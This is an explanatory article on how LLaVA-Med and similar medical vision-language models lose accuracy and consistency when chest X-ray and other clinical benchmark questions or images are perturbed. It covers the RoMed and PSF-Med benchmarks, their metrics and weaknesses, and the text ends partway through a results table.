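# How LLaVA-Med and similar medical vision-language models perform on perturbed clinical benchmarks

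## What LLaVA-Med is and how a robustness gap is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Medical VLMs work with X-rays, scans and pathology slides. For example, a user can supply a chest X-ray and ask "Is there a pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung), and the model writes an answer. Researchers call this task medical visual question answering, or medical VQA. They usually score models on fixed sets of images and questions with known answers. LLaVA-Med, which Microsoft introduced in 2023, is an early open medical VLM and a common reference point in later tests.

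A model that scores well on a fixed test set may do worse if a doctor words the question differently or the patient moves during the scan. To test this, researchers make a controlled change to the image or text, called a perturbation, and run the model again. The robustness gap is the difference between the original score and the new one. Published gaps are hard to compare because they depend on the model version, the test set, the type of change and how the drop in score is calculated.

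### From image to answer

LLaVA-Med consists of an image encoder, a projection layer and a language model. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) built it by further training LLaVA, a general-purpose VLM, on biomedical material, without changing its design.

Suppose the input is a chest X-ray with the question "Is the heart enlarged?". The image goes first to the encoder, which the review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) identifies as CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained on ordinary images and their captions. The encoder divides the image into squares, 14 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a list of numbers that describes its content in the context of the whole image. The projection layer, a single matrix, then converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, which has about 7 billion parameters,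 receives the converted squares and the words of the question as one sequence. It calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, adds one to the answer, and repeats until the answer is complete.

In symbols, if X is the combined sequence of image patches and question words, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the pieces of the answer, the model calculates

P(answer | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

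The image enters this formula only as part of X, and nothing in the formula forces the answer to depend on the image. If most training questions that begin "Is there evidence of" had the answer "yes", the model can give "yes" a high probability from the wording alone. Researchers therefore have to test for visual grounding, the dependence of an answer on what the image shows.

### How Microsoft trained it

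The training data came from PMC-15M, a collection of 15 million figures and captions from biomedical articles in PubMed Central. In the first of two training stages, Li and colleagues gave the model 600,000 figures and trained it to reproduce their captions. They updated only the projection matrix and left the encoder and the language model frozen, so this stage did little more than connect biomedical images to words the language model already had.

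The second stage trained LLaVA-Med to converse about images, using 60,000 images of five types: chest X-rays, CT, MRI, microscope slides of tissue and photographs of whole specimens. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, wrote several rounds of questions and answers about each image. It received the caption but not the image itself. For the best-performing version of the data, it also received sentences from the article that mentioned the figure. This time the team updated both the projection matrix and the language model. On eight A100 processors, the first stage took about 7 hours and the second about 8.

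The image encoder stayed frozen throughout training, so the standard LLaVA-Med processes radiographs with a network trained on general images. Any slant in the captions also carries over into the dialogues. In the model's code repository, Microsoft's *LLaVA-Med* (2023), the developers warn that published figures may contain too many positive findings and extreme cases. A model trained on such figures might be biased toward finding disease, though the warning is not evidence that LLaVA-Med is.

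Many of the scores that later papers quote were measured after Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a narrower task, using the training portion of each benchmark. Before fine-tuning, one version correctly answered 61.4% of VQA-RAD's closed-ended questions, which have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. After 15 passes through the VQA-RAD training questions, accuracy was 84.2%. For open-ended questions, which take a free-text answer, the team reported recall, the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. Recall rose from 28.2% to 61.5%. This measure is lenient because it does not penalize extra words. If the reference is "left lung", the answer "right lung, not left lung" scores 100%.

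### Versions and comparison models

"LLaVA-Med" in a results table can mean several models. Version 1, described in the 2023 paper, uses a language model from the LLaMA family. Version 1.5, released in May 2024, uses Mistral-7B. Microsoft's catalogue entry for it, *LLaVA-Med-v1.5-Mistral-7B*, dates its training to April 2024. *Worse than Random?* (2024), which introduced the ProbMed benchmark, reports 52.3% accuracy for version 1 and 68.4% for version 1.5 on the same individual questions.

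Two smaller variants came from outside Microsoft. In *Med-MoE*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained their own LLaVA-Med on Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, for a fair comparison with their own small model. Their group at Zhejiang University later used Phi-2 and StableLM variants in its study of reworded questions, *Knowing or Guessing?* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and replaced the single projection matrix with a two-layer network. On open-ended VQA-RAD questions with the original wording, recall was 51.6% for the StableLM variant and 54.5% for the Phi-2 variant, against 61.5% for Microsoft's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. A performance drop measured on one version is therefore not a direct estimate of the drop in another. Some papers do not specify the version. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists the model only as LLaVA-Med.

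MedGemma is the medical model that appears most often alongside LLaVA-Med. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a medical adaptation of the general-purpose Gemma 3, in sizes of 4 and 27 billion parameters. Google retrained the image encoder on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and texts.

Studies differ in which general-purpose models they use for comparison. Cui and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-flash, while Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All four are small, low-cost models, so their results are weak evidence of how the same companies' strongest models would perform. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, paired each medical model with a general counterpart, LLaVA for LLaVA-Med and Gemma for MedGemma, which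 makes it easier to isolate the effect of the medical training.

### The source test sets

Most perturbation benchmarks alter an existing test set, and four sets come up repeatedly. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-RAD. *PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers pathology, and *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) covers radiology in two languages and is larger than VQA-RAD. *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues) is the largest of the four.

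| Test set | Images | Questions | Form of question | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 315 (X-ray, CT, MRI) | 3,515 | Closed-ended and open-ended | "Are the lower lung fields normal?" |
| SLAKE | 642 (X-ray, CT, MRI) | 14,028, in English and Chinese | Closed-ended and open-ended | "Does the image contain left lung?" |
| PathVQA | 4,998 (pathology) | 32,799 | Half yes/no, half open-ended | "Where is increased fibrosis?" |
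| OmniMedVQA | 118,010 (12 imaging types) | 127,995 | Multiple choice, 2 to 4 options | "What imaging modality was used to capture this image?" |

VQA-RAD is the smallest of these benchmarks, and its questions are the closest to how clinicians talk. Fifteen clinical trainees wrote questions as they would put them to a colleague, then paraphrased one another's. The most common of the 11 question types is the presence of a finding. Of the 451 test questions, 151 are paraphrases of others in the test set, so VQA-RAD has included a small test of robustness to human rewording since 2018. Papers usually report one score for closed-ended questions and one for open-ended questions, which doesn't show whether rewording a question changes a model's answer.

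VQA-RAD also reuses most of its images across the training and test sets, which can distort robustness gaps. Li and colleagues count 313 images in the training set and 203 in the test set, but the dataset has only 315 images, so at least 201 must appear in both. Google used a different split for this reason. A model fine-tuned on the original split has already seen nearly every test image, paired with other questions. Its original score may therefore be inflated, and part of any drop under perturbation may come from losing that familiarity.

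SLAKE avoids the problem because Liu and colleagues split it by image, with 450 images for training, 96 for validation and 96 for testing. Physicians wrote or chose the questions, which cover ten content types, including position, organ, shape and abnormality. Some questions need outside knowledge, such as "Which organs in this image belong to the digestive system?" Liu and colleagues also balanced the answers, so that the answer to a question like "Is this a study of the abdomen?" is "yes" as often as "no". As a concession to older methods, every answer in the test set also occurs in the training set.

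PathVQA is larger because software generated most of its questions. He et al. took images and captions from two pathology textbooks and an online library, and used grammatical rules to turn caption sentences into questions. To get questions with the answer "no", they replaced a key phrase with one from another caption. They proofread the results, but some questions remain awkward or vague ("What is on the surface?"). Google dropped PathVQA from MedGemma's training data because of potential quality problems.

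Hu and colleagues converted 73 existing image-classification datasets into multiple-choice questions and used GPT-3.5 to vary the wording and invent wrong options. Disease diagnosis makes up 57% of the items; the rest concern the imaging method, the body part, the severity of a lesion and other attributes. Random guessing scores between 25% and 50%, depending on the number of options. *MedMO* (2026) reports scores on this set of 44.3% for LLaVA-Med-7B and 93.3% for its own best model, so findings about LLaVA-Med describe a system well behind newer medical models even on unperturbed inputs.

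### Four kinds of perturbation

Every perturbation test depends on a claim about what the right answer should be after the change. This claim differs for reworded text, degraded images, false or missing evidence, and real differences between patients or equipment.

When only the wording of a question changes, the correct answer should stay the same. For example, "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" ask about the same finding. It is difficult to make sure that a rewording is equivalent. Sadanandan and Behzadan kept a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. Negation complicates this because it reverses the correct answer even though the facts about the patient are the same. Lau and colleagues give the pair "Are there abnormal findings in the lower lung fields?" and "Are the lower lung fields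 normal?". If the correct answer to the first is "yes", the correct answer to the second is "no", so a benchmark that only checked whether the two answers matched would count a consistent model as inconsistent.

The answer should also stay the same when an image is degraded, as long as the finding remains visible. Once it doesn't, the right answer is "cannot tell". Cui and colleagues simulate 12 general faults, such as noise, blur and rotation, and 28 specific to particular imaging methods, such as the streaks that metal causes in CT. They set five levels of severity using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The mildest level has an SSIM between 0.90 and 0.98, and the harshest between 0.50 and 0.59. SSIM measures similarity across the whole image, so a mild blur could erase a small nodule, while a large collection of fluid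 might remain visible under heavy noise. Since the answer key is the same at every level, some of the drop in performance at the harshest levels may come from images on which no reader could give the listed answer.

False evidence and missing evidence call for different responses. When a question refers to something the image does not show, the correct answer changes, usually from "yes" to "no". *Worse than Random?* tests this with adversarial pairs, each combining a question about a true finding with a question about a false one, and gives credit only if the model answers both correctly. A model that always says "yes" scores 50% on the separate questions and 0% on the pairs, while a model that guesses at random scores 50% on the questions and 25% on the pairs.

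If the tester removes the image or replaces it with a blank one, the correct answer to a question about the patient becomes "cannot tell". Declining to answer like this is called abstention. Many tests offer only "yes" and "no". In those tests, the score without the image, called the no-image baseline, shows how much of the test a model can pass from the text alone. A related check substitutes another patient's image. The correct answer then depends on the new image, so it may or may not change.

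Testers can also use real differences between patient groups or equipment instead of artificial changes, for example by comparing results on images from two hospitals or two types of scanner. Each image has its own correct answer, but the model's accuracy should stay the same across the groups. A systematic difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift, and *SURE-VQA* (2024) builds its tests around such shifts. Sadanandan and Behzadan's questions also allow this kind of comparison, with chest X-rays from Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. These tests are the closest to clinical use, but their results are harder to interpret. A lower score at one hospital could come from differences in how common each disease is, how severe the cases are or how radiologists label them.

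### Measuring the loss

The absolute drop is the original score minus the perturbed score, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the original score. When the Zhejiang group reworded the VQA-RAD questions, recall for its StableLM variant of LLaVA-Med fell from 51.6% to 26.5%, an absolute drop of 25.1 points and a relative drop of 49%. Comparing one paper's absolute drop with another's relative drop is therefore misleading.

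Neither the absolute nor the relative drop accounts for guessing. Suppose that a model falls from 80% to 65% on yes-or-no questions with balanced answers. The absolute drop is 15 points and the relative drop is about 19%. But random guessing would score 50%, so the model has lost half of its original 30-point advantage over guessing. A mean drop can also hide a large failure. Cui and colleagues average the drop over all the faults in a category at a given severity, and a moderate mean can combine many harmless faults with one that ruins the result.

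Flip rate measures consistency instead of correctness. It is the share of cases in which a change that should not matter alters the model's answer. For a question q with a set of paraphrases, Sadanandan and Behzadan record a flip if at least one paraphrase p gets a different answer from the original:

Flip(q) = 1 if M(p) ≠ M(q) for at least one paraphrase p of q; otherwise 0

Here M(q) is the model's answer to q, and the flip rate is the average of Flip(q) over all questions. The rate depends heavily on whether it is computed per question or per paraphrase. If each of a question's four paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the flip rate would be 5% per paraphrase but about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) per question. *PSF-Med* defines the rate per question but gives its main results per paraphrase.

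A score and a flip rate can disagree completely. Take an invented test of 100 yes-or-no questions, each asked once in its original wording and once reworded:

| | Correct after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct originally | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong originally | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, so the absolute and relative drops are zero, but 20 answers have flipped, 10 from correct to wrong and 10 from wrong to correct. The absolute drop depends on the difference between those two groups (10 − 10), while the flip rate depends on their sum (10 + 10). With one rewording per question, the absolute drop therefore can't exceed the flip rate, but it can be much smaller. The 10 corrected answers don't help the patients whose answers became wrong.

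McLaughlin and colleagues found a more extreme case in LLaVA-Med v1.5. They showed it 100 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia, and asked for one-word answers to six versions of the question. Accuracy was 50% for every version. The F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases the model detects, was 0 when they offered the options "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and 67 when they asked directly whether the image contained pneumonia. With accuracy at 50%, those scores mean the model answered "no pneumonia" for all 100 images under the first wording and "pneumonia" for all 100 under the second.

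Flip rate is also incomplete on its own, because a model that answered "pneumonia" to every image under every wording would have a flip rate of zero despite being useless. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore also ask each model the questions with a uniform grey image in place of the X-ray, and count how often the answer stays the same.

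## LLaVA-Med on reworded questions, the RoMed benchmark

RoMed tests whether a medical VLM can still answer benchmark questions after they are reworded. Jiang and colleagues introduced it in *Knowing or Guessing?*, which appeared at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in September 2025. The dataset has 144,000 questions derived from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, split into training and test sets. On the test set, two small variants of LLaVA-Med lost 11 to 30 points of recall on open-ended questions and 11 to 26 points of accuracy on closed-ended ones. Language models wrote and checked all the rewordings, so some of this loss may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning.

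### A chain of three models

HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, a medical VLM, wrote a caption for each image. HuatuoGPT-o1, a text-only medical model, received the caption with the original question and answer, and wrote reasoning steps connecting them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the caption and reasoning to write new questions and answers. Finally, GPT-4o checked that each new question required the same medical knowledge as the original and no more.

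Every original question has three rewordings, one each at the word, sentence and semantic (meaning) level. If the total of 144,000 includes the originals, there are 36,000 of them. In a reply to the conference's reviewers, Jiang and colleagues describe word-level changes as fine-grained and the other two as coarse-grained. One reviewer objected that the paper lacks a detailed taxonomy.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a similar dataset in *Bridging the Semantic Gaps* by asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for ten rewordings of each question in several test sets, including SLAKE. They did not sort the rewordings by level, but the versions of one SLAKE question fit RoMed's three levels well and serve as examples here. The correct answer to every version is "irregular", and the last column gives the answers of MUMC, an older medical VQA model.

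| Level | Question | MUMC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "What is the shape of the kidney in the picture?" | not listed |
| Word | "What is the form of the kidney in the image?" | "irregular" |
| Sentence | "How is the kidney shaped in the image?" | "symmetrical to the bone marrow" |
| Semantic | "What is the contour of the kidney in the image?" | "circular" |

### How far the scores fell

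The StableLM variant of LLaVA-Med has a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, even smaller than the Phi-2 variant's. The table shows the scores Jiang and colleagues report for both variants on the original test sets and on RoMed. Scores are recall for open-ended questions and accuracy for closed-ended questions, both in percent.

| Variant | Test set | Question type | Original | RoMed | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
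|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM | VQA-RAD | Open-ended | 51.6 | 26.5 | 25.1 | 48.6% |
| StableLM | VQA-RAD | Closed-ended | 75.4 | 61.9 | 13.5 | 17.9% |
| StableLM | SLAKE | Open-ended | 82.2 | 52.1 | 30.1 | 36.6% |
| StableLM | SLAKE | Closed-ended | 82.7 | 72.1 | 10.6 | 12.8% |
| StableLM | PathVQA | Open-ended | 33.2 | 22.3 | 10.9 | 32.8% |
| StableLM | PathVQA | Closed-ended | 89.5 | 68.4 | 21.1 | 23.6% |
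| Phi-2 | VQA-RAD | Open-ended | 54.5 | 35.6 | 18.9 | 34.7% |
| Phi-2 | VQA-RAD | Closed-ended | 79.8 | 63.9 | 15.9 | 19.9% |
| Phi-2 | SLAKE | Open-ended | 82.1 | 60.1 | 22.0 | 26.8% |
| Phi-2 | SLAKE | Closed-ended | 86.5 | 71.9 | 14.6 | 16.9% |
| Phi-2 | PathVQA | Open-ended | 34.0 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 43.5% |
| Phi-2 | PathVQA | Closed-ended | 90.4 | 64.1 | 26.3 | 29.1% |

The paper's abstract reports a 40% decline in recall, and its results section reports a decline of nearly 50% on VQA-RAD. Both are relative drops, and no score fell by 40 percentage points. The VQA-RAD figure matches the StableLM variant's 48.6%. The paper does not explain the 40% figure, but the StableLM variant's relative drop in recall averages 39% over the three test sets.

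Closed-ended accuracy seems to fall less than recall, partly because guessing limits how far it can drop. Lau and colleagues found that 92% of the closed-ended questions clinicians wrote freely for VQA-RAD were yes-or-no questions, with the two answers equally common, so guessing would score about 50%. The StableLM variant's lead over guessing shrank from 25.4 points to 11.9, and the Phi-2 variant's from 29.8 to 13.9, so each lost slightly more than half its lead.

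Differences between training runs are probably too small to explain these drops. On the six original tests, the Phi-2 variant's scores differ by at most 3.2 points from those Jiang and colleagues report for the earlier Phi-2 variant in *Med-MoE*. Images repeated from training can't fully explain the drops either, because the largest drop in recall was on SLAKE, whose training and test sets share no images.

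If rewording left the correct answers unchanged, the drops in closed-ended accuracy imply that at least 13.5% of the StableLM variant's answers on VQA-RAD, and at least 21.1% on PathVQA, differ from its answers to the original questions. The paper does not say whether the RoMed scores include the original questions. If they do, the loss on the reworded questions alone is a third larger than the table shows.

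Ma and colleagues found a similar drop with other models and a different question writer. M2I2, an earlier medical model, scored 81.2% on SLAKE but 64.4% on the version with rewordings, and MUMC fell from 84.9% to 59.8%. The original scores came from the papers that introduced the models, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

But rewording does not always lower a model's score. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four VLMs on pathology slides and found no detectable change in accuracy when questions were paraphrased, although 8% to 23% of the answers changed. The LLaVA-Med variants may have been unusually fragile, since they were small and nine passes through a narrow set of training questions may have tied their answers to familiar phrasing. Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and several other models only on the original questions, so their results do not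 show whether rewording lowers larger models' scores as much.

### Whether the rewordings ask the same thing

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question. GPT-4o checked whether each pair drew on the same medical knowledge, which is a weaker condition than having the same answer. Lau and colleagues give the pair "Is the heart seen in the image?" and "is the heart seen on the left?". Both questions require only basic anatomy, but for a patient whose heart is on the right, the answers are "yes" and "no". Such mismatches arose when clinicians paraphrased each other's questions, even though they had been told to keep the answers in agreement.

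Questions reworded by a model can change meaning in the same way. One SLAKE question asks for the largest organ in the picture, and the correct answer is the lung. Gemini's rewordings, which Ma and colleagues judged to have the same meaning, include "Which organ is most visible in the picture?" and "What is the most noticeable organ in the image?". A model could reasonably answer "heart" to either, but that answer would be marked wrong.

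Recall has a further weakness here because GPT-4o wrote the answers as well as the questions. If the original answer is "right upper lobe" and the new one is "the lesion is in the right upper lobe", a model that still answers "right upper lobe" matches three of eight words, so its recall falls from 100% to 37.5%. The paper does not specify whether the reference answers kept their original wording.

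Jiang and colleagues argue in their reply to the reviewers that the check is fairly reliable because the changes mainly affect the text. But the text alone does not always determine whether two questions have the same answer. For example, the largest organ is also the most noticeable in some images but not in others. GPT-4o is also weak at interpreting the images, as it answered only 64.0% of the original closed-ended VQA-RAD questions correctly.

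PSF-Med has a stricter rule than RoMed, requiring both wordings to always have the same answer. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question, and Sadanandan and Behzadan kept an average of 3.5 after a second model applied the rule. Their research group, SAIL Lab, also reports that clinicians audited 1,200 pairs. GPT-4o may write better paraphrases than GPT-4, but RoMed has no comparable human check.

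A rough calculation suggests how much of the drop faulty rewordings could explain. Suppose every semantic-level question, a third of the total, was so flawed that the StableLM variant could only guess, and that guessing scores 50% on closed-ended questions. Its closed-ended accuracy on VQA-RAD would fall from 75.4% to about 67%. The reported score is 61.9%, so even then about 5 points of the drop would have to come from the word and sentence levels. On SLAKE, though, the same assumptions would account for the whole closed-ended drop. For open-ended questions, a score of zero on the semantic level would reduce recall by a third, about as much as several of the relative drops in the table. A reviewer asked about separate scores for each level, which would show which explanation is right, but Jiang and colleagues left this for future work.

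### Two measures of consistency

Besides recall and accuracy, Jiang and colleagues report two measures of consistency, the mean absolute deviation (MAD) and the coefficient of variation (CV). For a cluster of N versions of a question, with scores x₁ to x_N, mean μ and standard deviation σ, they are:

MAD = (|x₁ − μ| + … + |x_N − μ|) / N

CV = (σ / μ) × 100%

The paper defines x as the model's "answer", which is usually not a number. The natural reading is that a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a share p of the answers in the cluster is correct, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The correct answers each lie 1 − p from the mean and the wrong ones p, so the formulas reduce to:

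MAD = 2p(1 − p)

CV = √((1 − p) / p)

Both measures then depend only on accuracy within the cluster. For four versions of a yes-or-no question with the same correct answer, the possible values are:

| Correct answers | CV | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 4 | 58% | 37.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 of 4 | 173% | 37.5% |
| 0 of 4 | undefined | 0% |

A model that gets one of four answers right is as consistent as one that gets three right, because in both cases one answer differs from the other three. MAD is the same for both, but CV is three times as high when only one answer is correct. A model can therefore improve its CV by becoming more accurate without becoming more consistent. CV is also undefined when every answer is wrong, and the paper does not describe how the team handled such clusters or combined results across clusters.

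Five of the paper's 12 MAD values exceed 50%, the maximum its formula allows for scores between 0 and 1, even with partial credit. The highest is 58.6%. The MICCAI version prints the same formula and does not explain these values. Dividing by N − 1 instead of the printed N would raise the limit to 67% for clusters of three or four questions. All five values belong to models without the team's remedy, so the reported improvements in MAD depend on them.

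Ma and colleagues propose another measure, TAR-SC, which averages the accuracy within each group of equivalent questions. It doesn't isolate consistency either, because a model that gets half the versions of every question right scores 50%, and so does one that gets every version right for half the questions and every version wrong for the rest. Their simpler count of how many versions receive the same answer measures consistency more directly, as long as accuracy is reported with it.

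### Training against rewording

Jiang and colleagues try to reduce this drop in performance with a method called consistency and contrastive learning (CCL). It leaves the model's design unchanged and combines two training losses, which are quantities minimized during training.

The consistency loss adds up the ordinary training loss for the original question and its three rewordings:

L_consistency = L(original) + L(word) + L(sentence) + L(semantic)

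Each L gets smaller as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The training is in effect fine-tuning on a larger set of questions, because no term compares the model's answers to two versions of a question.

The contrastive loss works on the model's internal representation of a question and its image, a list of numbers that the team obtains by averaging over the whole input. It rewards the model for giving a question and its rewordings similar representations, and for keeping other questions in the same training batch apart. For one rewording, the loss is:

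L_contrastive = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(sⱼ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the original and its rewording, and each sⱼ is the similarity between the original and another question. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The team sums this loss over the three rewordings and averages the result with the consistency loss.

To separate the two effects, the team trained the Phi-2 variant with each loss alone and with both. The table gives recall and accuracy on RoMed, in percent.

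| Training | VQA-RAD recall | VQA-RAD accuracy | SLAKE recall | SLAKE accuracy | PathVQA recall | PathVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 35.6 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 71.9 | 19.2 | 64.1 |
| Consistency only | 40.7 | 65.0 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 20.3 | 64.9 |
| Contrastive only | 44.5 | 74.6 | 65.1 | 74.6 | 24.6 | 70.0 |
| Both | 54.1 | 81.4 | 70.4 | 82.7 | 32.7 | 82.8 |

The contrastive loss helps more than the consistency loss on every score. The paper also compares CCL with plain fine-tuning on the RoMed training set, and the plain fine-tuning scores are identical to the consistency-only row, as the formula implies. The two losses together help more than their separate gains would suggest. On PathVQA, accuracy rises by 0.8 points with the consistency loss, 5.9 with the contrastive loss and 18.7 with both. The paper doesn't explain this large interaction or report repeated training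 runs that could confirm it.

Plain fine-tuning produced larger gains for Ma and colleagues. It raised accuracy on their expanded SLAKE set by 12.8 points for M2I2 and 16.4 for MUMC, compared with 1.6 points for LLaVA-Med on RoMed's closed-ended SLAKE questions. They used different models and about ten rewordings per question, instead of RoMed's three. However, when Jiang and colleagues doubled the number of rewordings, CCL's scores changed by only −0.3 to +1.2 points.

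With CCL, the StableLM variant's recall on reworded VQA-RAD questions rose from 26.5% to 48.1%, and its accuracy from 61.9% to 79.8%. Scores on the original questions also improved, most of all on VQA-RAD, where the same variant's recall rose from 51.6% to 62.7%. According to the paper, CCL keeps the loss from rewording within 20%. This holds for 11 of the 12 relative drops, but the StableLM variant's recall on VQA-RAD still falls by 23%.

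The abstract's claim that CCL improves consistency by 50% does not match the paper's consistency measures. CV fell by 9% to 29%, and MAD by 18% to 28%. The 50% figure may come from recall, which had an average relative gain of 49% over both variants and all three test sets, but recall measures correctness, not consistency. The paper also plots the model's representations of rewordings, which are more similar after CCL. The contrastive loss trains the model to make them similar, so the plot is weak evidence of better answers.

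Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma to keep its probabilities of "yes" and "no" the same when a question was reworded. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. When the loss rewarded only consistency, the model learned to answer "yes" to everything, so they added a term that rewarded correct answers. The combined loss lowered the flip rate on paraphrased chest X-ray questions in two datasets, though by less in the second.

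RoMed's evidence for CCL is narrower because the same chain of models wrote both the training and the test rewordings. The model may have learned to handle GPT-4o's style of rewording and still fail on a clinician's. One reviewer asked for results on outside datasets, and Jiang and colleagues replied that they had followed LLaVA-Med's choice of test sets. They also report no separate score for the clinicians' paraphrases in VQA-RAD's test set.

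## Contradictory answers to equivalent chest X-ray questions, the PSF-Med benchmark

PSF-Med measures a medical VLM's flip rate, which is how often it contradicts itself when asked the same question about a chest X-ray in different words. Sadanandan and Behzadan introduced the benchmark in 2026, with 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases. It compares a model's answers with one another, not with a reference answer as RoMed does. Some models with low flip rates give mostly the same answers when the X-ray is blank, so a low flip rate does not show that a model is using the image.

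PSF-Med is only indirect evidence about LLaVA-Med, because Sadanandan and Behzadan did not test that model. The closest model they tested is LLaVA-Rad, a version of LLaVA trained on radiology reports.

### The rule for accepting a paraphrase

The X-rays come from the MIMIC-CXR (US), PadChest (Spain) and VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) collections. PadChest supplies more than half the questions. About 81% of the questions ask whether a finding is present, and most of the rest ask where it is.

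GPT-5-mini judged whether each paraphrase would have the same answer as the original question for every possible chest X-ray. "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Does the image demonstrate fluid in the pleural space?" meet this criterion because a pleural effusion is fluid in the space around the lungs. "Can you rule out pleural effusion?" does not, because the correct answer for a patient with an effusion changes from "yes" to "no".

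The filter is imperfect. SAIL Lab reports that a second judge, Claude Haiku, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 91.6% to 94.4% of pairs, and that the clinicians audited 1,200 pairs, about 1.3% of the total. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) acknowledge that some paraphrases turn "Is X present?" into "Can you rule out X?". For the PadChest questions in that paper, rule-based labels flag 750 of 4,251 paraphrases (18%) as changing the type of question.

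Some medical synonyms are also doubtful. One of the paper's sample flips replaces "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung", and another replaces "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". Pneumothorax and atelectasis are different findings. The first is air between the lung and the chest wall, and the second is a loss of air from the lung. A model could therefore reasonably answer "no" to a question about pneumothorax and "yes" to one about a collapsed lung for the same patient.

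Still, faulty paraphrases are probably not the main cause of flips. When Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the flagged paraphrases and those that reversed the question, the number of questions on which a fine-tuned MedGemma flipped fell only from 114 to 104. Models also tend to flip on different questions, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs of models. If bad paraphrases caused most flips, most models should flip on the same questions.

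### Flip rates by model and dataset

*PSF-Med* gives its main flip rates per question, while SAIL Lab's later leaderboard gives them per paraphrase. For MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR, the paper reports 15.6% per question and 4.8% per paraphrase. The per-paraphrase rate estimates the chance that one rewording changes the answer, and the per-question rate estimates the chance that at least one of several clinicians who word the question differently gets a different answer.

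The per-question rate also rises with the number of paraphrases, from 12.4% for questions with three to 15.1% for those with four and 18.2% for those with five. If flips were independent at 4.8% per paraphrase, the rate for four paraphrases would be 17.9% rather than 15.1%, so flips tend to cluster in the same questions.

The table shows the per-paraphrase rates from SAIL Lab's August 2026 leaderboard, which covers 12,791 yes-or-no questions, slightly under half the benchmark. The last two columns instead show per-question rates from an earlier version with 19,748 questions, before GPT-5-mini filtered the paraphrases. All rates are percentages.

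| Model | MIMIC-CXR, per paraphrase | PadChest, per paraphrase | VinDr-CXR, per paraphrase | MIMIC-CXR, per question (earlier) | PadChest, per question (earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 6.4 | 13.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| CheXone | 8.2 | 12.0 | 11.1 | – | – |
| MedGemma-4B | 8.3 | 13.4 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 42.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 7.4 | 17.8 | 0.8* | 9.3 | 26.8 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 15.6 | 0.8* | 11.6 | 35.9 | 58.2 |
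| RadFM | 13.7 | 32.8 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 58.0 |

*The model answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions.

The counting method alone can't explain the difference between the two sets of results. On PadChest, LLaVA-Rad's answers flipped on 0.8% of paraphrases. With about 4.3 paraphrases per question, that means its answers could have flipped on at most about 3.4% of questions, yet the earlier result was 58.2%. The questions, the paraphrases or the test procedure must have changed enough to greatly alter the model's behaviour.

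The larger MedGemma's advantage is also unstable. In the earlier results, the 4-billion-parameter model flipped on more than four times as many PadChest questions as the larger one. On the leaderboard, it flips slightly less on PadChest, although the larger model has the lowest average flip rate. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* confirms that both models trained on MIMIC-CXR, which may be why they flip least on that dataset in the leaderboard results. The card also warns that this training may have made MedGemma more sensitive to the exact prompt than Gemma 3.

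These rates exclude answers that the scoring software could not read as "yes" or "no", including "cannot determine". So a model that answered "cannot determine" to one wording and "yes" to another would not count as having flipped.

General-purpose models answered only the 500 hardest questions from each dataset. The paper reports results for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the leaderboard also lists larger models. SAIL Lab warns against comparing these models' rates, which are percentages of paraphrases, with rates for the full benchmark.

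| Model and setting | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | VinDr-CXR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
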